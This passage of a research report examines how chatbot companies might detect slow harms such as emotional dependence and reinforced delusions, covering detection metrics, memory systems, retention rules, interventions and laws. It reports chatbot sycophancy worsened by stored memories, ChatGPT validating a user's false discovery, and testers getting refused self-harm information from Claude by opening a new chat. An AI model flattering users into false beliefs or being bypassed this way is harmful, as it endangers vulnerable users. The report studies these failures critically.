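Like the SHIELD supervisor, these detectors help protect privacy because the company does not have to assess the user's mental state. Akpinar and colleagues also recommend testing detectors on synthetic and outside data, so that staff do not have to read private conversations routinely. Replies can still reveal private details, because they often repeat what the user said, as in "I'm so sorry about your divorce."

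The disadvantage is that the system does not measure the user's condition. A chatbot that claims to be in love with the user gets the same score whether that user is a contented novelist or a person who has stopped sleeping. The system also would not flag Martin's chats about football.

The list has gaps for delusions too. It covers a promise of unconditional agreement, but not ordinary flattery or telling a user that a false belief is true, so it could miss much of what ChatGPT told Allan Brooks about his supposed mathematical discovery. The researchers say their list is not exhaustive and that work is still needed to find out which patterns predict harm to users. Until that work is done, a high score is a reason to fix the chatbot but only weak evidence about the person using it.

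### Early detection on social media

Since at least 2017, researchers have been trying to detect mental health problems early from people's posts. In the eRisk competitions, which have covered depression, self-harm, eating disorders and gambling, a program reads a person's posts in order. At each step it can raise an alarm, which is final, or wait for more evidence.

Ordinary precision and recall ignore how long the program waited, so the organisers needed a measure that penalises late alarms. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the original one, the early risk detection error. In the 2017 competition, a missed case cost 1 and a false alarm cost about 0.13. A correct alarm after k posts cost:

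1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−o))

The value o works as a deadline. If o is 50, the penalty for a correct alarm is less than 0.01 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 posts, and more than 0.99 after 55 posts, which is almost the same as the penalty for missing the person altogether.

That is a very abrupt penalty, as Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, point out. The competition now also reports a gentler measure, which multiplies F1 by a speed factor:

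speed = 2 − 2/(1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k−1)))

Speed depends on the median number of posts read before a correct alarm. It is 1 when the median is one post, .97 at 8 posts, .74 at 69 and about .50 at 142.

In 2025 the programs read whole Reddit discussions involving 102 people with depression and 807 others. The run with the highest F1 (.85, or .82 after the adjustment for speed) had a precision of .77 and a recall of .94, and typically needed only eight of a person's discussions. Several other programs flagged everybody, which gave them perfect recall and a precision of .11, the base rate. If only 1% of people had been depressed, the highest-scoring run's precision would have been about .21.

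The best result is impressive, but "early" means early in the record, not necessarily early in the illness. The depressed users' records covered more than four and a half years on average. A program that identifies someone as depressed from their first eight discussions is probably detecting how that person always writes, and they may have been depressed before the first discussion.

The labels also give little information about timing. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) explains that users in the 2017 data were labelled as depressed if they had written something like "I was diagnosed with depression". The organisers removed that post, but the user could have written it years after the symptoms began.

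### Moments when someone's mood changes

A second line of research looks directly for changes in a user's mood. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) studied 500 users of TalkLife, a peer-support network. Three annotators read 18,702 posts and marked where a user's mood changed suddenly (a "switch") or gradually intensified (an "escalation").

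People found it very difficult to label switches and escalations. All three annotators agreed on only 8% of the posts that at least one of them had marked as part of a switch, and on 19% for escalations. The researchers accepted a label when two of the three agreed.

The best model processed the posts in sequence and had an F1 of .32 for switches and .51 for escalations. The best model that processed each post separately scored .29 and .44, so context helped modestly. The sequential model detected long escalations better than short ones, which is encouraging for detecting slow harms.

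The model's mistakes show why a personal baseline matters. Most people on TalkLife write about their troubles, so the model learned to treat a gloomy tone as normal. When one cheerful user became tired and withdrawn, it flagged the cheerful posts as the change in mood and missed the gloomy ones.

The researchers found these stretches of text by looking for days when a user began posting much more or much less. *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023) tested this approach and found it promising for locating periods with many mood changes. A company could use the same approach to choose which conversations to examine, since counting logins takes little effort and reveals less about users than reading their messages.

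Language models haven't made the task easy. *LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on TalkLife posts. Without special training, their average F1 across the three labels was never above .30. Training on sequences of posts raised the best result to .38, still well below the .58 of the specialised 2022 model, although the two studies divided the data differently. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so today's much stronger models might do better. In other recent work, *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) had three language models vote on a person's state of mind in each post.

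### What carries over to chatbots?

The same testing procedure would suit detectors of harm from chatbot use. A detector should receive a user's history in order, without access to later messages, and lose points for a late alarm. Otherwise it could score highly by recognising a crisis only once it is obvious to everyone.

Lateness needs to be measured differently for slow harms, though. The eRisk measures count from a person's first post, so the earliest possible alarm comes on that post. An alarm that early is probably a lucky guess, because the change hasn't happened yet. Lai and Mihailidis count the days from the start of the simulated decline, which is a better starting point, but with real people somebody has to find out when the decline began.

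The time scales also differ. Each TalkLife sample covered about two weeks, so even a "gradual" escalation was much faster than Martin's, which took four months. A model trained to recognise depression or low mood may also be no use for detecting dependence, which can make people feel better at first.

People may write more frankly to a chatbot than on social media because the chat is private, and the chatbot can ask them questions. In a 2025 eRisk pilot, programs interviewed 12 simulated people and tried to judge how depressed they were. Clinicians had agreed on the right answers in advance. *eRisk 2026* (2026) continues with conversational tasks.

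One limitation is common to both settings. Tsakalidis and colleagues warn that their method depends on what users choose to disclose.

### What would it take to validate a detector?

Researchers could measure how well a detector works if they had chat histories from consenting users whose lives they also followed outside the chat. They would need to enrol people who had recently started using a chatbot. If 1% of users became dependent within six months, a study of 5,000 people would include only about 50 cases, so a measured recall of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

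Researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions every month or so. Suitable scales for dependence are only starting to appear. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) tested one that distinguishes practical from relational dependency, but surveyed people only once. It also notes that little evidence yet links such dependency to worse well-being or social functioning. Researchers would therefore also have to measure sleep, work and contact with friends, and ideally ask someone who knows the user.

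The comparison group should be people who use the chatbot just as heavily and for similar purposes but remain well, because an easier comparison would make the detector seem more accurate than it is.

Comparing users in the same weeks would also show whether the chatbot itself had changed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that the share of GPT-4.1's replies with "corrective friction" (roughly, pushback) rose from 2.9% to 6.0% over four weeks, and changes in what users brought to the conversations did not seem to explain the rise. A system that monitored only one user could mistake the effects of such a shift for a change in that person.

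The researchers would have to fix the detector and its alarm threshold before seeing the results, then test it on people whose data was not used to build it. They should also compare it with much simpler methods, such as counting hours of use or asking users once a month when they last saw a friend. If either method identified as many of the same people just as early, the company would have no good reason to analyse users' conversations.

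## What would a chatbot need to remember, and what risks does memory add?

A system can detect that Martin's fourth month differs from his first only if it has information from the first. The language model keeps no lasting record of their conversations. It writes each reply from the text that other software gives it, so the company has to decide what to store between conversations, how long to keep it and which programs can read it.

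### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it holds | What reads it | Slow harm it could help reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | The open conversation and any instructions added to it | The model that writes the reply | Delusion reinforcement within one long thread |
| Saved facts | Notes for personalisation, such as "has a sister in Leeds" | The model that writes the reply | A false belief that keeps returning |
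| Safety record | Notes or flags about earlier danger | Safety software, sometimes the model or staff | Any of the three, if the company records the signs |
| Usage data | Times, durations and numbers of chats | The company's other software | Emotional dependence and, more weakly, social withdrawal |

Saved facts can be a poor record of change, because updating them can erase what was true before. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots increasingly store facts about the user as text and insert them into the model's instructions in later conversations. Companies want these facts to be up to date. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026), a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts from the new date. Updating facts in the same way would replace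 "sees friends three times a week" with "sees friends once a fortnight". The new note would be accurate, but the evidence of withdrawal would be lost unless the company had kept the old note.

Information in one record may also not reach the software that needs it. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 partly from activity times, usage patterns and conversation topics. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered accounts with an age of 19, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the version for teenagers.

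The same testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both came in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which testers sent close to 400 prompts over several chats. Common Sense Media suspects that the reminders depend on the length of a single chat. If so, Martin could talk for hours every evening without seeing one, as long as he kept opening new chats.

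Staff can read some of these records too. When OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or conversation for possible violence, trained reviewers examine the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

### OpenAI's safety summaries

Suppose Ines tells a chatbot on Monday that she doesn't expect to be around for her birthday. On Wednesday she opens a new chat and asks how to find a new home for her cat. The question looks harmless unless the chatbot has a note of Monday's remark. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes notes of this kind, which the company calls "safety summaries".

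A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. They are short, factual notes about earlier events that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and can then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long.

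Users can't avoid this kind of safeguard by switching off ordinary memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the memory setting controls personalisation, and that ChatGPT makes limited use of context for safety whether or not that setting is on. This safety use may also apply in temporary chats.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations. When warning signs were spread across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI had also retrained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, so the notes alone may not account for the gains.

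OpenAI reports these improvements without the underlying rates. A 39% increase could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. The chatbot would still fail in most test conversations in the first case, but hardly ever in the second.

OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If raters gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, between 2% and 7% of the relevance ratings were below 5, compared with between 17% and 66% of the accuracy ratings. The summaries were nearly always relevant, but factual errors were more common. The average doesn't show how serious those errors were. A summary might give the wrong day or attribute a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user.

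In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is good evidence that the summaries don't disturb ordinary use, but it can't show what happens to the few users whose summaries are wrong.

The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biological and cyber risks, but it doesn't mention emotional dependence, delusions or social withdrawal. The cross-conversation safeguard it tested with GPT-6 Astra in September covered the same two areas. In August it extended a separate system, its alerts to parents of teenagers, to cover eating disorders.

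### How other safeguards treat earlier conversations

Those parental alerts may also depend on a user's history. Common Sense Media's testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. Alerts came only for two accounts with weeks of such conversations. Testers sent 990 prompts from the first account, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources. These triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The 450 prompts sent from the second account also triggered two alerts, each within the hour.

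Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the accounts that triggered no alert had been linked for longer. Still, four alerts are not much evidence for Common Sense Media's conclusion. A detector that ignores history and usually misses could produce the same results, because an account that sends hundreds of worrying prompts gives it hundreds of chances to trigger an alert.

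If the alerts need a long history, they are badly suited to someone like Ines, whose first message is already an emergency. A chatbot that builds up a record over weeks should still check each message on its own.

Anthropic's published safeguards for suicide and self-harm work on a shorter timescale. A classifier scans active conversations on claude.ai, and when it detects a risk, the site shows a banner with crisis services. Anthropic's protocol does not describe a safety record that carries over between conversations. In tests from March 2026, Common Sense Media's *Claude* found that the chatbot made good use of earlier signs of distress within a conversation. But when Claude refused to give detailed information about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, they could then get it by opening a new chat, even with memory on.

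Anthropic has since changed Claude's memory to leave out health and other sensitive subjects by default. This protects privacy but makes ordinary memory a poor substitute for a safety record. Users can choose to include sensitive subjects, and Claude then notifies them each time it saves something on those subjects. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* cites David Gewirtz of ZDNET, who doubts that such notices would reassure someone who is struggling. The notices might also lead that person to stop mentioning the problem, so that neither the chatbot nor any safety system could respond to it.

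### Twelve weeks of a dependence record

Nadia, another invented user, illustrates what an equivalent record of dependence would need. She starts using a chatbot after a break-up and, unlike Martin, writes about her life.

| Week | Hours of use | Chats after midnight | Other support she mentions | What she writes about being without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Sister, friend, counsellor | Nothing |
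| 4 | 5 | 1 | Sister, counsellor | Nothing |
| 8 | 9 | 4 | Sister | Planned a week off but lasted two days |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | None | Nothing |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | None | Panicked during an outage |

Over the twelve weeks, Nadia's use more than triples, she stops mentioning other support, and she tries to stay away but fails. No single row would establish this pattern, but together the rows would justify carefully asking her how she is getting on.

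If the company deletes everything after four weeks, the record at the end of week 12 begins with week 9. Nadia's use looks steady at ten hours a week, and the failed attempt from week 8 is gone. The record still includes her panic during the outage, but she looks the same as someone who has always used the chatbot this much and never had other support.

A short retention period makes much more sense for notes about a crisis. A note that Ines plans to hurt herself before morning matters a lot the next day and probably the next week. A year later, it might lead the chatbot to treat an ordinary question about headache tablets as a warning sign. Early deletion also limits the harm from a mistaken note or a data breach. Some people have repeated crises, so any deadline will sometimes mean a note is deleted too soon. But the chatbot can usually respond to a new crisis without remembering the old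 one.

Nadia's record could consist of a few weekly numbers and perhaps a dozen dated sentences, with no need for her transcripts. Some of the sentences would give possible innocent explanations, such as the break-up. Every sentence would need to specify whether Nadia was describing herself or a fictional character, and whether she or the chatbot raised the subject. The company could use the numbers to detect a change statistically and the sentences to interpret it.

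The most important entry is the one for week 1, when nothing is wrong. A safety summary can start after a worrying message, but it is too late to record Nadia's baseline once she shows signs of dependence. The company would have to keep the record from the start for every user it wanted to protect. If one user in a hundred became dependent, 99 of every hundred records would be about people who did not.

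One compromise would be to keep weekly totals of use for a year and delete the written notes after a month. This would be much less intrusive, but it would delete the record of Nadia's failed attempt to take a week off, which is better evidence that she has lost control than her hours of use.

Frequent notes also mean more chances for mistakes. If each of 12 weekly notes had an independent 5% chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one would be 46%. Suppose that in week 3 Nadia drafts a short story whose narrator can't sleep unless an AI talks to her, and the system records that Nadia can't sleep without the chatbot. When she later mentions a late night before a flight, the chatbot asks whether she is relying on it too much, and she replies irritably that she isn't. If the model writing the next note can see the first one, it may describe her as defensive about her dependence,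 which would turn her correction into further evidence for the mistake.

### How memory can strengthen a false belief

Ordinary memory can also contribute to the harm that a safety record is supposed to detect. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry memories between sessions, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether such memories make models more sycophantic. In a case like theirs, a chatbot might have a stored note that a user is convinced his dreams predict share prices, and the user then asks whether there is good evidence that people can foresee events. The right answer doesn't depend on his beliefs, so the chatbot fails if the note shifts its answer towards his view.

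The researchers deliberately made the test difficult. A language model wrote sets of memories and questions, and a search program kept varying those that drew bad answers from three target models. The researchers tried the most effective sets on three more models, then had people check every case for realism. This produced 200 sycophancy cases. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how badly the memories had affected it, with 3 or more counting as a failure.

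Across 18 models, the median failure rate was about 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5%, and three models failed every case.

The researchers searched for cases that cause trouble, so these figures don't mean that memory spoils 97% of ordinary answers. A model also failed a case if any one of its three answers was bad. If all the cases were equally hard, a model that gave a bad answer 69% of the time would fail 97% of them, since 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 0.97. Real cases vary in difficulty, so the share of bad single answers would be between 69% and 97%. Failures dropped substantially when the researchers disabled the memories, which is much better evidence of harm from memory than the 97% figure.

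Giving the model only relevant memories didn't work well. When another model chose which memories to include, sycophancy hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because the note about prophetic dreams is highly relevant to a question about foreseeing events. A strict filter that admitted only memories very similar to the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it also removed most of the benefit of having a memory. Failures to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

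A newer experiment, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the trouble comes from how memory systems write their notes. The researchers generated short conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked five models a related question. Each model received either the whole earlier conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had taken from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer.

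On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer 1.6% of the time when given the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time when given notes from the memory system Mem0. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 5.7% and 41.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes per moral question, so even one sentence could change an answer.

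Bensal and colleagues attribute much of this to notes that keep what the user said but omit the chatbot's correction. With Mem0, the switching rate was 43.7% when the chatbot in the earlier conversation had supported the user and 42.1% when it had pushed back. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake. On the moral questions, accurate memories led models that had been wrong to switch to the right answer 72 to 87% of the time.

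People with delusions are unlikely to make that admission. If Allan Brooks had argued with a sceptical chatbot for an hour, its memory could still have held only the note "has discovered a weakness in internet security". A better note would record when he began claiming this, that the chatbot had found no evidence for it and that he still disagreed. Bensal and colleagues found that including the chatbot's side of the conversation and summarising the whole history both reduced sycophancy.

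Giving the model the full history does not reliably solve the problem either. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 49% of factual questions correctly without memory and 31% with the full earlier dialogue. The difference from Bensal and colleagues' result may be due to the weaker model or to different conversations. GPT-5.4 also did worse with a longer history in the DelusionEval experiment.

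A remembered belief can also change an answer when the user's question doesn't state an opinion. Xiang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space, after the system has stored that their school taught them it was. In a preliminary test, adding a mistaken memory before a factual question reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised its rate of sycophantic errors from 24.3% to 52.3%.

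All three studies used artificial memories or conversations and scored individual answers, so they can't show that memory makes a real person's delusion worse over months. But the risk is plausible, because a stored belief can affect every later conversation on the subject, including ones when the user might have been open to doubt.

### What happens when a user deletes a chat?

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete what a system has learned from it. The table combines rules from OpenAI's memory page, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

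| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety summary | A limited time, with no published figure |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety |
| ChatGPT saved memory, after the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the memory too |
| Log of a deleted ChatGPT saved memory | Up to 30 days |
| Details ChatGPT drew from past chats, after the user turns this feature off | Scheduled for deletion within 30 days |
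| Claude memory, after the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the memory too |

Companies can keep the conversations themselves for much longer. Common Sense Media reports that Anthropic extended its retention period from 30 days to five years. A court order can also interfere with a company's deletion schedule, as one did in OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*.

A company that keeps a dependence record would have to decide whether deleting chats also deletes the figures drawn from them. If Nadia deletes her chats from the first month and the company deletes that month's weekly figures too, her baseline is gone. If it keeps the figures, she has erased less than she probably thinks. Either choice might be defensible, but she would need to know which one the company had made.

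Users can also ask the chatbot to forget. One of Common Sense Media's testers, posing as a 13-year-old, described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it had all been a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. Some retractions are true, so keeping every retracted statement in ordinary memory would be unfair to people who were joking. But deleting them all would let someone in trouble erase the warning signs with one message.

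Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude don't add to the chatbot's memory. If Nadia moved her late-night conversations into temporary chats because she was ashamed of them, a record based only on her saved chats would make her appear to be recovering. Usage data might still include those hours, provided the company counted temporary chats. But many people use temporary chats for privacy, so switching to them is not in itself a sign of dependence.

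Shared accounts can make a user seem more or less dependent than they are. If Nadia's flatmate began using her account for job applications, the total hours would rise, which would make her seem more dependent, but a smaller share of the conversations would be about feelings, which would make her seem less so. A safety note about one of them could also affect the chatbot's replies to the other, or reveal something private.

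Even a perfect record from one company would miss what users tell other companies' chatbots. Anthropic is testing a feature that lets users import memories from other AI products, which could help a new chatbot understand someone's situation. But an imported list of facts is unlikely to contain the weekly figures needed for a baseline. It could also include a false belief but leave out the conversation in which another chatbot challenged it.

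## What should follow when a worrying pattern is found?

When Ines writes that she plans to hurt herself before morning, the chatbot has a few hours at most and must act on the information available. A false alarm would be far less harmful than doing nothing. Martin's habit took four months to form, so waiting another week to learn more would probably do him little harm. The company's evidence about him is also much weaker, so it needs that week to ask him a question or try a small change and see what happens.

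A crisis message wouldn't suit Martin either. Ines can use a suicide hotline number tonight, but Martin would be puzzled to receive one after a chat about Saturday's match, and he might be insulted that the app took him for a suicide risk.

Any sign of immediate danger should still trigger the crisis response at once, whatever the company had planned to do about the slower pattern.

### How sure does a company need to be?

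Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that a flagged user really is in trouble, B the good that a response does such a user, and H the harm it does to someone flagged by mistake. The response is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

Suppose a gentle question has a benefit of 10 if the flag is right and a harm of 1 if it is wrong. The question is worth asking if the flag has more than a 9% chance of being right. If phoning a relative has a benefit of 20 and a harm of 30, that chance would have to be above 60%. With these invented values, a flag that is right one time in six would justify asking the question but not phoning the relative.

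A user's answer when asked whether they would struggle without the chatbot also changes p, the chance that they are dependent. In an earlier example, dependent users were 12 times as likely as others to say yes, so a yes would raise p from one in six to about 71%. That is high enough to justify calling a relative, but a user who has just admitted the problem can decide for themselves whether to involve one.

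A company can't work out B and H from a detector's accuracy. Interrupting a relationship that someone finds supportive is a harm, and it may be worst for people with little other support. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want users and experts to help set the thresholds. They also argue that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response.

### From a different reply to a human reviewer

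The least intrusive step is to change the chatbot's replies. Nguyen and colleagues propose a graduated scheme that matches the change to the behaviour that keeps recurring:

| Recurring pattern | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The user defers to the AI on emotional matters | Ask for the user's own judgement first, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer |
| The AI is becoming the user's only support or replacing other people | Encourage the user to consider other sources of support |
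| The relationship with the AI keeps causing distress | Remind the user that AI relationships have limits, and that the AI's behaviour, memory or personality may change |

If Nadia asked every evening whether to answer a message from her former partner, the chatbot would first ask what she was inclined to do. The last response in the table seems most likely to backfire, because someone who has just panicked during an outage may panic more if told that the companion could change. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any of these responses.

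The trials by Kirk and colleagues are the best evidence that a chatbot's manner matters, and in them people relied slightly less on the cooler versions. But each person used the same version throughout, so the trials can't show what happens when a warm chatbot turns cool. For delusions, the evidence that a running score can make replies safer comes from simulated users.

The chatbot could also ask Martin how he has been sleeping and when he last saw a friend, which might make him notice the change himself. Sharma and colleagues suggested periodic check-ins, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested reflective ones, but neither team tested whether they help.

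Another option is to show Martin a chart of his own use, such as twenty minutes a day in the first month and two hours in the fourth, and let him interpret it. The company would then make no claim about his health, and Martin can take into account what he knows about the friends, which the company doesn't. Neither the trials by Kirk and colleagues nor the one by MIT and OpenAI tested whether such charts change habits.

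Some laws already require break reminders. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires one at least every three hours when the company knows the user is a minor. China's new measures on human-like AI services (full translation in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) require one after every two hours of continuous use at any age. Neither text gives a reason for its interval or evidence that reminders reduce dependence. The reminders also depend on the length of a session, not on how long the habit has lasted, so a novelist who worked with the chatbot all afternoon would see one and Nadia might not.

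Limits go further because they end the session, but the evidence for them is indirect. The two-week break from AI that Zhao and colleagues tested had small social benefits, but the participants had volunteered and few of them had used AI mainly for company. A limit imposed on a dependent adult might just send them to a different app. Children could also switch to another operator's chatbot under California's new limits, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), because the two-hour daily maximum covers only chatbots under one operator's control. Limits that people choose for themselves are easier to defend, and they might have helped Nadia when she tried to take a week off.

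A trusted contact is someone the user names in advance, such as Martin's sister. A contact is especially useful for a slow harm because she may know what the chat logs leave out. China requires providers to collect an emergency contact or a guardian's details, but tells them to use these only when a user faces serious danger or a major financial loss. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT's alerts to parents often failed to arrive, and the tests didn't show whether alerts help when they do arrive. A contact can also be part of the problem. SB 1119 doesn't require a company to notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. When the company does notify a parent, it must tell the child.

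Human review is the most intrusive of these options, because a stranger reads private conversations. There may also be nobody to do the work. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that developers often offer AI mental health support because clinicians are scarce, yet many proposed safeguards depend on clinicians. A review the user requests raises fewer objections. Allan Brooks wanted OpenAI to look at his case, but nobody knows whether reviewing it promptly would have helped him recover sooner.

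### The harm that sudden removal can do

A company could also take the chatbot away altogether, but this can itself cause serious distress, as it did for some users of the Soulmate companion. Their accounts don't show how common such reactions are or how long they last.

A much larger removal took place in China on 15 July 2026, the day the new measures came into force. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the country's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas users had built, ten days after announcing the change. In March the apps had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, though not all of them had personas. Some people mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry about losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. Some parents of young children were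 relieved.

The companies were complying with a rule against inducing emotional dependence, but many of the dependent users it was meant to protect lost their companions at short notice. These users may also have remained dependent, because smaller apps kept running and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around chatting with personas.

The AI-DICE paper classifies such losses by whether the developer planned them and whether it warned users. An unplanned server failure without warning is the most abrupt kind. An unannounced planned update can also feel abrupt, and it may leave the chatbot running but so altered that users no longer recognise it, which the paper calls "zombie AI". Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* mentions Replika users who mourned the altered version after a policy change.

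The paper recommends softening the loss with a minimum notice period, countdown reminders and a gradual reduction in use, at a pace the user helps to set. The chatbot would "scaffold then fade", helping a lot at first, then gradually leaving more to the user. If a gradual ending is impossible, users should at least get a clear explanation, a summary they can keep and directions to other help. People at high risk should have a longer transition and, where possible, human support.

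These recommendations draw mainly on psychotherapy. In one qualitative study that the paper cites, clients felt better prepared for the end of therapy when they had agreed on it with the counsellor than when the counsellor had imposed it. The paper acknowledges that closing a server is different because nobody negotiates it with the user. It presents a framework, not trial results, so it can't show that tapering off a chatbot works better than stopping at once.

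Gradual change suits dependence better than delusion. A chatbot that has been telling a user he has found a fatal weakness in the internet should immediately stop agreeing, but stay polite and available. Giving him a copy of the old conversations is risky, because he could paste them into another chatbot and carry on.

### Should companies monitor users for slow harm?

The main argument for monitoring is that the company may be the only one able to notice the pattern. Martin may not realise how much his habits have changed, and each of his friends may assume that he's seeing the others. Help Net Security notes that people often can't report this kind of harm while it is happening to them.

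The company also bears some responsibility, because it decides how warm the chatbot is, what it remembers and how often it sends notifications. According to a California State Senate press release supporting SB 243, companies market social chatbots to people who are lonely or depressed. A company that does this and never checks whether its customers are becoming lonelier can't convincingly call the harm unforeseeable.

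Still, monitoring prevents harm only if a helpful response follows, and the evidence for most of the available responses is thin. The harms of monitoring itself are easier to foresee. A record that Nadia is "probably dependent" is a guess about her mental health that she never agreed to, and it could embarrass her or count against her if it leaked. Such records could also stigmatise people who are content with an unusual relationship. And if Nadia learns that mentioning panic leads to a flag, she may stop mentioning it, and the company would lose its best evidence.

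Commercial misuse may be the most serious danger. A dependence score shows which customers would find it hardest to leave, and a company could use that information to set subscription prices. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could reuse such signals to personalise their products or increase engagement. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, telling users about the monitoring and giving them some control over it.

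Adults also have a right to live as they choose. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, finds that American law lets people decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. Autonomy is a strong reason not to interfere with someone who is happy with a companion. Nadia, however, tried to take a week off and couldn't, so it is a weaker reason to leave her alone. Helping her keep to her own plan would respect her choice.

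These objections are strongest against stored scores and calls to relatives, and hardly apply to a usage chart that only the user can see.

### Correcting the chatbot for everyone

An intermediate position is that developers should correct the AI's behaviour for all users without diagnosing any of them. Microsoft's detectors, which check the chatbot's replies for risky behaviour, would suit this approach. So would the view of 42 state attorneys general, who call sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely. *SB 1119* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes their letter to AI developers.

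SB 1119 takes much the same approach for children. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively or suggesting that the child needs to return often. The chatbot also may not try to diagnose the child, unless it is a regulated medical product. These rules don't require companies to identify which children are becoming dependent.

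The great advantage of correcting the chatbot is that mistakes do little damage. If a detector wrongly flags a reply, the user gets a slightly less warm reply, and no one records a false statement about the user's health. But it wouldn't help Martin, whose chats contain nothing to correct. It could also upset people who value the chatbot's warmth, so a company that changes its chatbot's manner for everyone should announce the change in advance.

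A chatbot can "diagnose no one" and still respond to what people write. If Nadia mentions that she panicked during an outage, the chatbot can respond to that in the same conversation without keeping a record about her.

Correcting the chatbot's behaviour for everyone seems the best place to start, because it requires neither an accurate detector of dependence nor stored health data. For people like Martin, a company could add opt-in usage charts and check-ins. These would miss people who don't want to know whether they have a problem, but monitoring those people without their consent would need much better evidence of benefit than we have now.

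### What the laws require

Most of the laws require companies to recognise crises. Where they address slow harms, they mainly restrict how a chatbot may behave.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What a provider must recognise | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Extreme distress, danger to life, major financial loss and signs of overdependence | Both |
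| California's SB 243 | In force | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Crises |
| California's SB 1119, for children | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 | Imminent threats of suicide or self-harm | Both, but slow harms only through design rules |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Crises |
| New York's new law for minors | Signed 28 October 2026 | Whether the user is an adult | Both, through banned features |
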